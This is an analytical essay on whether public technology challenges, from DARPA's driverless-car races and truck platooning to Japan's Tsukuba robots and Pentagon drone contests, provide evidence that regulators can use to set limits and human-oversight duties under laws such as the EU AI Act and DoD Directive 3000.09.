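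Contests with real people need more care. The Act generally exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 60, a company testing one of the listed sensitive uses outside a sandbox needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. The test may last up to six months and be extended once for up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A contest that used invented applications would probably avoid these conditions. One that sorted real applicants for real jobs would have to meet them, but it would provide better evidence.

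The Act refers to benchmarks in two relevant places. Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but gives a good score no legal effect. The Commission must also consider benchmark results and level of autonomy, among other criteria, when it decides whether to classify a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, as posing a systemic risk. A public result can therefore count formally, but a high score can lead to additional duties, including safety evaluations and incident reports, rather than permission. This gives developers a reason to understate what their models can do, so the Commission should prefer results from tests that developers don't control.

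The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 therefore doesn't yet bind any of these systems, and organisers have about a year to develop supervision tests before the first systems have to comply.

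Cars and aircraft mostly stay under their own safety laws, and the Commission has to include the AI Act's requirements when it writes new rules under those laws. David Fernández Llorca of the Commission's Joint Research Centre and colleagues argue, in an article summarised by The Regulatory Review, that it is hard to tell which of a vehicle's AI systems count as safety components. Software that alerts a remote operator is a good example, since the vehicle can drive without it but the operator needs it to oversee the vehicle.

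### The St. Gallen Grand Challenge

In 2023, the University of St. Gallen's Grand Challenge tested how well the draft AI Act works in practice by having teams assess real AI applications against it. Burri (2023), in *A challenge for the law and artificial intelligence*, calls it a new type of challenge that borrowed its format from public competitions in engineering and computer science, and he cites reports on DARPA's Robotics and Subterranean Challenges. The Swiss Drone and Robotics Centre organised a boot camp, and the research arm of Switzerland's defence procurement office supported the contest.

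In St. Gallen, unlike in a robot contest, the teams were the assessors. When a robot reports a casualty, the judges know whether anyone is there, but the legal questions the teams answered, such as whether an application is high-risk, may have no agreed answer until a court gives one. A good result could show that a team had read the law carefully and argued well, but not that the application was safe. It also had no legal effect, since no authority could approve anything under a draft law.

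The draft was also still changing. Version 2.0 of the rulebook dates from 7 July 2023, about three weeks after the European Parliament adopted its position on the Act. Negotiators didn't agree on the final text until that December, and it included exceptions to the high-risk category that weren't in the Commission's original proposal. A team's classification of an application could have been correct in July but wrong by the time the Act became law. Burri's account of the contest isn't independent, because he ran it.

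Even so, the format could help an authority more than another robot race would, because it can reveal where a rule is unclear. Suppose five teams assess the same hiring system, and three find its human oversight adequate while two do not. Only four of the ten pairs of teams agree. If trained assessors disagree this often, companies will too, and the authority should write clearer guidance before it starts to impose fines. The organiser could also plant a defect, such as a stop button that hides the screen while the software keeps running, and count how many teams find it. The judges would then know the correct answer, and the count would show how far an authority can trust a paper assessment of human oversight.

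### Whether a public result counts

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Informally" means that a company may submit the result and the authority may ignore it.

| Regime | Status | Where a challenge result could enter | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not in force before the end of January 2027 | Safety case and checks on simulations | Informally, once in force |
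| UN Global Technical Regulation | Template for national law | The same, if a country adopts it | Not at all by itself |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | The manufacturer's validation results | Informally |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 | Evidence that a vehicle is safe with nobody watching | Informally, once the system starts |
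| US federal vehicle rules | No rule for automated driving | Requests for exemptions | Informally for exemptions, otherwise not at all |
| US state permits | Differ from state to state | Applications in states that examine safety evidence | Informally at most |
| US drones, Part 107 | In force | Applications for waivers | Informally |
| US drones, Part 108 | Final version under White House review | Technical standards | Not directly, on the proposal |
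| AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Technical documentation, or a sandbox exit report | Informally, but an exit report counts formally |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | The Commission's decision on systemic risk | Formally, for benchmark results |

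## Whether challenges have changed the rules: four cases

Under nearly all of today's approval rules, a company may include a challenge result in its application file, and the authority may ignore it. Challenges could still have shaped the rules by persuading lawmakers that a technology was ready or by showing them where it still needed a person. A law passed a few years after a famous contest is weak evidence of such influence, because lawmakers also hear from companies, which run their own tests.

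The table puts the same four questions to each case.

| Case | What the public saw | Rule that came later | The person's duty under it | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Robot cars in mock city traffic | Nevada's law of 2011, California's of 2012 | Nevada: an operator with a special licence endorsement. California: a test driver ready to take over | One engineer and one company |
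| European Truck Platooning Challenge, 2016 | Columns of trucks crossing borders to Rotterdam | A political agreement between ministers, eight days later | None | A minister's statement made beforehand |
| Tsukuba Challenge, since 2007 | Small robots on public pavements | Japan's traffic-law change of 2023 | A remote operator who must drive safely | Order of events |
| AlphaDogfight, 2020, and Drone Dominance, 2026 | Software beating a fighter pilot, and drones competing for orders | The Pentagon's weapons policy, revised in 2023 and again under review | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Order of events for the first contest, none for the second |

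### The Urban Challenge and the first driverless-car laws

Six robot cars finished DARPA's course through mock city streets in November 2007. The Las Vegas Review-Journal connects the race to Google's driverless-car project through Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team came second and who later joined Google to lead the project. The newspaper also says the race prepared the cars for pedestrians, among other things, although the course had none. A legislator who knew the race only from the press could easily have believed that the cars could handle pedestrians, which nobody had tested.

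According to Physics Today's *Google lobbies Nevada to allow autonomous cars* (2011), which summarises a New York Times report, Google's cars had driven more than 140,000 test miles on California roads, over 1,000 of them entirely autonomously. Nevada couldn't have estimated a failure rate from the entirely autonomous miles, because they are presumably the ones on which nobody stepped in. It would have needed to know how often the drivers took over during the other 139,000 miles, and what would have happened if they hadn't.

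Google went to Nevada after running into regulatory trouble in California, according to David Goldwater, the lobbyist who steered the law through the legislature. The Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun in self-driving car industry* says Nevada acted "at the behest of Google". Minutes of the Nevada Senate Committee on Transportation (2011) list Goldwater as attending for Google on 22 February, about four months before the bill became law.

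The bill, Assembly Bill 511, covered both privileges for owners of alternative-fuel cars and rules for autonomous vehicles (Nevada Legislature, *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*). Calo (2011), in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, thought that self-driving cars should already be legal, since no law forbade them, and that the bill would mainly remove doubt. The April version required the state's transport department to authorise testing in certain areas and to let vehicles that met its standards onto the highway. The signed version required the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write safety and performance standards. The legislature therefore told an agency to set a limit instead of setting one itself.

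The law created a driver's licence endorsement for people who operate autonomous vehicles, and a companion bill would have exempted them from the ban on distracted driving. The two are hard to reconcile, because the endorsement implies a trained operator with something to do, while the exemption implies one who may look away. That is roughly the difference between levels 2 and 3 on SAE's scale. The Urban Challenge, which banned drivers, had produced no evidence on either level.

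The DMV's rules followed in early 2012. Lake Tahoe News' *Nevada creates rules for self driving vehicles* (2012) lists Google, carmakers, testing professionals, insurers, universities and police as the department's partners in writing them. Google took the governor for a ride in July 2011, the month after he signed the law, so the ride can't explain the law, though it may have helped when the department wrote the rules.

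Those rules first required two people in a test car. The Las Vegas Sun later described permits that lasted one year, required 10,000 miles of previous driving, and often kept a car off the highway or out of fog. Companies also had to pass a road test with state officials. A challenge could support such limits on the operating domain, but here they rested on company mileage and a single drive with officials. The 10,000 miles didn't have to be free of faults, and even a fault-free record would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 3,300 miles.

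California's own law, passed in 2012, required a test driver in the driver's seat who could take over immediately. Bryan Walker Smith, who led Stanford's programme on automated driving law, told the Las Vegas Sun that Nevada's law had been something of a stepping stone for Google to test in California, which then moved quickly. He also doubted that passing a law had led to more testing anywhere.

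The only reference to a contest found in connection with the Nevada law comes from a commentator. Stanford CIS (2011), the blog of a law centre at Stanford, responded to the signing by noting that Nevada had once hosted the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race without traffic. The writer also stressed that evidence from a controlled environment was still needed to show that autonomous cars were safe, so he evidently didn't think the races had supplied it. *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017), the legislature's own account of its actions, mentions no challenge.

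Nevada loosened its rules in 2017. Assembly Bill 69 lets a car drive with no human operator if it can detect a failure of its driving system and bring itself to a safe stop or another reasonably safe state. This requirement replaced a duty of the human operator. The law also made testers report certain crashes. A witness before the Nevada Senate Committee on Transportation (2017) explained that the state was scaling back the DMV's authority, including some safety standards, because the technology had advanced. That is a reasonable ground for reopening a rule, but to judge the new one, a committee would also want figures on how often cars reached a safe state after a failure.

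The race therefore influenced these laws, but indirectly. It trained engineers and made Google willing to invest, and Google then asked for a law. Without the race, Google would probably have needed longer to assemble a team. But the conditions that Nevada and California attached have no traceable connection to the race, and neither state could have learned from it how well a test driver takes over.

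### Trucks in convoy, 2016

Platooning trucks drive close together in a column, linked by radio so that those behind brake and accelerate automatically with the first. The short gaps cut air resistance and save fuel. In April 2016 the Dutch government, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, organised the European Truck Platooning Challenge. DAF, Daimler, Iveco, MAN, Scania and Volvo each sent a column of two or three trucks to the port of Rotterdam. The Scania column drove more than 2,000 km and crossed four borders, according to the World Economic Forum's *These trucks have just driven themselves across Europe* (2016).

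That title is exaggerated, because every truck had a driver on board. The event also wasn't a contest in the usual sense, since the manufacturers didn't race each other and nobody scored them against a published standard. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, said the challenge "was not a research project" and praised it for learning by doing.

The best-recorded result concerned the law. Rijkswaterstaat's *Jaarverslag 2016 ITS RWS Team* (2017), the Dutch road authority's annual report on the work, records that the organisers needed 19 exemptions in five countries, all with slightly different conditions. Speed limits and minimum distances between vehicles differed from country to country. Automotive Logistics (2016) notes that the event aimed from the start to highlight both the benefits of platooning and the need for common rules. The finding deserves some caution because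 the organisers set out to demonstrate it. They did need the 19 exemptions, however, and any haulier who planned regular convoys would have met the same obstacle.

The exemptions could not settle how close the trucks may safely drive. At 80 km/h a truck covers 22 metres in a second. If the first truck brakes hard and the second driver takes one second to react before braking equally hard, the second truck needs 22 metres more than the first to stop, so with a 10-metre gap it hits the first truck. The second driver can steer, watch for cars that cut in, and take over manually if the link fails while there is still time to widen the gap, but can't serve as the fallback for braking. A rule that requires a driver in every truck would therefore look like human oversight, but protection against the main danger would still depend on the radio link and the brakes.

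Five countries applied different conditions to the same trucks in the same week, which is close to an experiment and might have helped to answer the question. If the organisers had logged each time a driver took over, with the gap, speed, traffic and country, regulators could have compared the conditions. The comparison would have been rough, because roads and traffic also differed, but it would have added little to the cost of the trip.

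Automotive Testing Technology International (2016) quotes the Dutch infrastructure minister, Melanie Schultz van Haegen, as expecting the experience of the trip to be "very useful" at an informal meeting of European transport ministers in Amsterdam on 14 April. There the ministers agreed the Declaration of Amsterdam, which called for a common European framework for connected and automated driving, if possible by 2019. This is the clearest documented link in the four cases between an event and what a government did next. It connects the trip to the meeting's agenda but doesn't show that the trip changed the declaration's text. The ministers met only eight days after the trucks arrived, when officials would normally have had a draft for some time, and the organisers didn't present their booklet of lessons to the EU's transport commissioner, Violeta Bulc, until 20 June.

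The Declaration was a statement of intent without legal force. It gave drivers no new duty and set no minimum gap. The EU's 2022 vehicle rules cover fully automated vehicles, not columns of trucks with drivers.

Interest in platooning was strong at first. Refrigerated & Frozen Foods' *Self driving vehicles compete in European Truck Platooning Challenge* reports that the supermarket chains Albert Heijn and Jumbo and the consumer-goods company Unilever wanted more tests with freight. Nevada allowed platooning in 2017, defining it as driving closer together than would be reasonable and prudent without the technology, but its legislature gave no sign that the Rotterdam trip had influenced it. In 2019 Daimler backed away from platooning because the fuel savings were smaller than it expected, partly because columns break up and have to re-form in traffic. Automotive World's *The hype around platooning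 is cooling* counted the Dutch event among several efforts worldwide to prove a technology that the industry was losing interest in.

Useful evidence came later from a smaller and less showy trial. From June to September 2022, the Dutch research organisation TNO ran two trucks on public motorways, using systems that had evolved from those of 2016. TNO's *Final evaluation report on vehicle data* (2023) explains that the wider project also examined the effects on motorway traffic and on the safety and service life of bridges. Trucks that follow closely put more weight on a bridge span at once. Two trucks 16.5 metres long fit on a 45-metre span if the gap between them is 10 metres, but not if it is 50. A road authority has to know how this affects bridges before it permits short gaps on a regular basis, and neither a demonstration drive nor a ranking of manufacturers would have provided that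 evidence.

Dutch officials did keep returning to the subject. Van Vliet, Jansen and Cornelissen (2019) reviewed the challenge's lessons three years later in *Truck Platooning an Update After the European Truck Platooning Challenge*. They worked for the vehicle authority, TNO and the road authority, so the people who would have to write or enforce a rule had learned from the event first-hand. That learning is hard to trace in a legal text, but it may be the challenge's most lasting result.

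### Small robots on Japanese pavements

The Tsukuba Challenge is the closest case to the town's delivery robots. Since 2007, teams have sent small robots along ordinary pavements and paths in Tsukuba, a science city north-east of Tokyo, among pedestrians and cyclists. The first courses were about a kilometre long. The organisers treat the event as a shared experiment more than a race, so speed matters little. A team member walks with each robot and can stop it.

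Tsukuba also became a legal test site. In 2010 the national government approved a special zone there for mobility robots, and trials on public pavements began the next year. The zone mainly served machines that carry a standing rider, such as the Segway, so it was not a direct continuation of the contest. The rider drives the machine and deals with any failure. A delivery robot has no one on board to do either, so a good record in the zone is weak evidence of what happens when the only responsible person sits in an office.

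Japan's parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in 2022, and since April 2023 the law has recognised "remotely operated small vehicles". They can be up to 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high. They may use pavements at up to 6 km/h and must give way to pedestrians. The company has to notify the prefecture's public safety commission beforehand, and each vehicle needs an emergency stop. The remote operator must handle the controls reliably and drive at a speed and in a manner that doesn't endanger anyone, given the road, the traffic and the state of the vehicle.

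The limits on size and speed match those that Japan already applied to electric wheelchairs, so lawmakers seem to have borrowed a category that pedestrians were used to instead of deriving a safe speed from trial data. That was a sensible way to start, since years of wheelchairs on pavements are better evidence about a slow object of that size than any contest could offer. However, a person in a wheelchair can see a child who has just stepped out of a shop, and the comparison does not show that whoever controls the machine would judge the situation as well.

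In preparing the law, officials mainly used company trials rather than the Tsukuba Challenge. From 2020, companies including Japan Post, Panasonic and Rakuten tested delivery robots on public roads under police permits. The government's 2020 growth plans called for trials with remote monitoring first and a decision on the rules afterwards, and a police panel of experts then worked on the new category. Official papers thus link the 2023 change to these company trials. It is much harder to find one that bases the speed limit or the operator's duty on a result from the Tsukuba Challenge.

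The contest may well have helped in less visible ways. It gave engineers more than a decade of practice with kerbs, crowds and poor satellite reception before companies applied for their permits. Residents and local police also saw slow robots pass without much trouble, which probably made the later trials less alarming. But a regulator can't derive a figure from either effect. Nor are they evidence that a law can work when one person watches many robots, if it sets the operator's duty without testing whether the operator can perform it.

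A person walked beside each robot in the Tsukuba Challenge, so it is also evidence about a different human role from the one in Japan's law. A regulator could test the legal role cheaply by keeping the companion in half of the runs and using a remote operator instead in the other half. In every run, an official with a separate stop button would follow the robot, out of its view. The difference in the number of late stops and blocked pedestrians would be the first direct evidence on the duty in the law.

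### Dogfights, drone orders and Directive 3000.09

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software from eight teams fought simulated air battles. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. The software was given its opponent's exact position, and it favoured head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid because of the collision risk. By the usual bound, five wins in five fights are consistent with the program losing up to 45% of such fights against the same pilot.

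Software of this kind then flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in December 2022, and the aircraft fought a practice dogfight against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots were on board and, according to DARPA, never had to take over during the dogfights. Moving from a simulator to a real aircraft with a person able to intervene is a good example of gates in use. Outsiders can learn little from this outcome about how well the pilots could have intervened, because nobody has published a test with planted faults.

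The Pentagon reissued its policy on autonomous weapons in January 2023, between the first flights and the dogfight. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023) attributes the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. AlphaDogfight could count as one of those advances, but the core of the policy dates from 2012, eight years before the contest. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the new version, like the old one, sets requirements but doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

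The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also sorts weapons by who chooses the target.

| Category | Who chooses the target | Does the weapon need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator picks one target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks | No |
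| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon does, and a person can stop it before it does unacceptable damage | Yes, except to defend bases, crewed platforms or unmanned vehicles against equipment such as missiles |
| Other autonomous | The weapon does, without further human input | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will break off the attack or request operator input. The second review also requires evidence that the screens, training and procedures let people exercise the required judgment, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial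 change to its algorithms, targets or environment requires a new review.

The directive sets no acceptable rate of wrong targets. It requires one official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and specifies that minimising failures doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The town faced the same problem, because a robot can stay safe by never leaving the kerb. A military contest could help most here, by measuring how often a weapon chooses the wrong target when the organiser adds decoys, civilian vehicles and jamming to the course.

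The directive exempts cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and mines from the senior review, and it allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and limited use of the waiver, and pointed out that the directive doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones. Transparency matters for anyone who wants to learn from the reviews, since the directive doesn't require decisions to be published.

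### What a place in the drone rankings proves

Drone Dominance had a direct and immediate effect on purchases rather than rules, because the Pentagon bases the size of its orders on the rankings. Military Times reports that the company Neros finished second, third and first in successive rounds and has earned about $100 million in orders. The contest tested close-quarters fighting and "deep strike", in which operators attack targets from beyond the range of enemy defences.

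Neros says its winning drone can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected. If that is the only way to use it, the drone is semi-autonomous under the directive and needs no senior review. The other leader, Perennial Autonomy, refers to "precise, autonomous engagement", which isn't one of the directive's categories. The rankings don't show whether an operator or the drone chose the target in its tests, and the answer determines which of the two procedures applies.

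The directive requires realistic tests against an opponent who adapts, even when the department buys the weapon through a prize contest. A published course with a known scoring rule is a poor substitute for such an opponent, but an order for thousands of drones creates pressure to treat the contest as the test.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* shows how much human control depends on the way a weapon is used. Some weapons can choose targets themselves, and only military policy keeps a person in charge of the decision. The article also describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks under the original order. An organiser could stage this with dummy tanks that disperse and other vehicles that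 cross the area, and count the drones that attack something outside the original group. Officials who write the definition could test it against the results, though the results wouldn't decide what the law of war permits.

The directive is under review again. In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update it. A week later, on 12 June, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect soldiers and allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

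Directive 3000.09 requires less human control than officials sometimes suggest. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't contain that phrase, and it has a review process for approving weapons that select and attack targets with no further human input. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected the same mistake about the 2012 version. A contest organiser who took the official's statement as the rule would test only weapons with an operator who approves each target, and would miss the weapons that the review process exists to assess.

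The Senate's defence bill would put some of this into law, NOTUS reports, including a duty to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. It would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but it doesn't define "appropriate". This is partly deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the setting. That is a fair reason not to have a single rule for all weapons. But the department could still state, for one drone in one kind of mission, how many seconds the operator needs to see the target and call off the attack, and a contest can supply that figure.

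### Can a promoter set limits?

The organisers in all four cases wanted the technology to succeed. DARPA exists to speed up military technology. Eckhardt's *European Truck Platooning Challenge 2016* records that the Dutch ministry published its leaflet on the truck challenge together with the road authority, the vehicle authority and the European carmakers' association. The vehicle authority decides on exemptions for such trials in the Netherlands. Nevada's motor department wrote its rules with Google and then described its programme as a way of attracting business.

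The Pentagon is bringing the tasks of testing drones and fielding them closer together. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a command for autonomous warfare, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a law firm's guide to the plan, describes an office that will prepare the command and prototype a buying process built on rapid testing and fielding. The office can already influence funding, purchases and testing priorities. An official there might find that a drone needs six more months of trials with operators while also being responsible for getting drones to the troops.

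The people who promote caution have fewer resources. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four reported requirements that weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that teaches those principles was allowed ten staff but had filled three posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken first steps to follow the principles, so the survey doesn't show that the weapons are unsafe.

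These facts support a serious objection to everything this method asks of an organiser. An agency with a mandate to promote a technology chooses the tasks, the weather, the scoring and which results to announce. Without falsifying anything, it can leave out the wet crossing at dusk, as the Urban Challenge left out pedestrians. A regulator who then sets the limit at the edge of what the contest covered will be relying on the organiser's ambitions while believing that the limit comes from evidence.

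Congress has dealt with this conflict before by separating promotion from regulation. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory work to a new body. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, Congress reduced the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote air travel.

Promoters still record failures, and their reports of failure are unusually credible. DARPA published the mile at which each vehicle stopped in 2004, when none finished, and cameras filmed humanoid robots falling over at its robotics challenge in 2015. DARPA wanted these challenges to succeed, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated the failures. Suppose good and bad results are equally likely, and an organiser reports all the good results and half of the bad ones as good. A result reported as good then has a one-in-three chance of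 being bad, while a result reported as bad is certainly bad. A regulator can therefore accept a promoter's reported failures almost at face value but should discount its reported successes.

This reply is strong for events that reporters can watch but weak for the rest. An organiser can't hide a robot that falls over in front of a grandstand, but it can easily leave out how often an operator nearly selected the wrong vehicle. The truck challenge's organisers recorded its legal obstacles in detail, including the number of exemptions, and those obstacles supported their argument for common rules. DARPA's off-road successor to the desert races ended without a published count of interventions. Drone Dominance's public rankings show only how competitors performed relative to each other. A regulator would want the number of drones that lost their link, missed or attacked something else, but rivals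 competing for a billion dollars have little reason to volunteer it.

The objection is therefore a reason to divide the work rather than ignore contests run by enthusiasts. The promoter has the money and the engineers, so it can recruit teams, pay the prizes and build the course. A body with no duty to promote should add its own conditions, set the thresholds, and keep and publish the records. In the town, the office trying to attract delivery companies may sponsor the test road, but the road-safety department should decide when the dummy cars come and how many late stops are too many.
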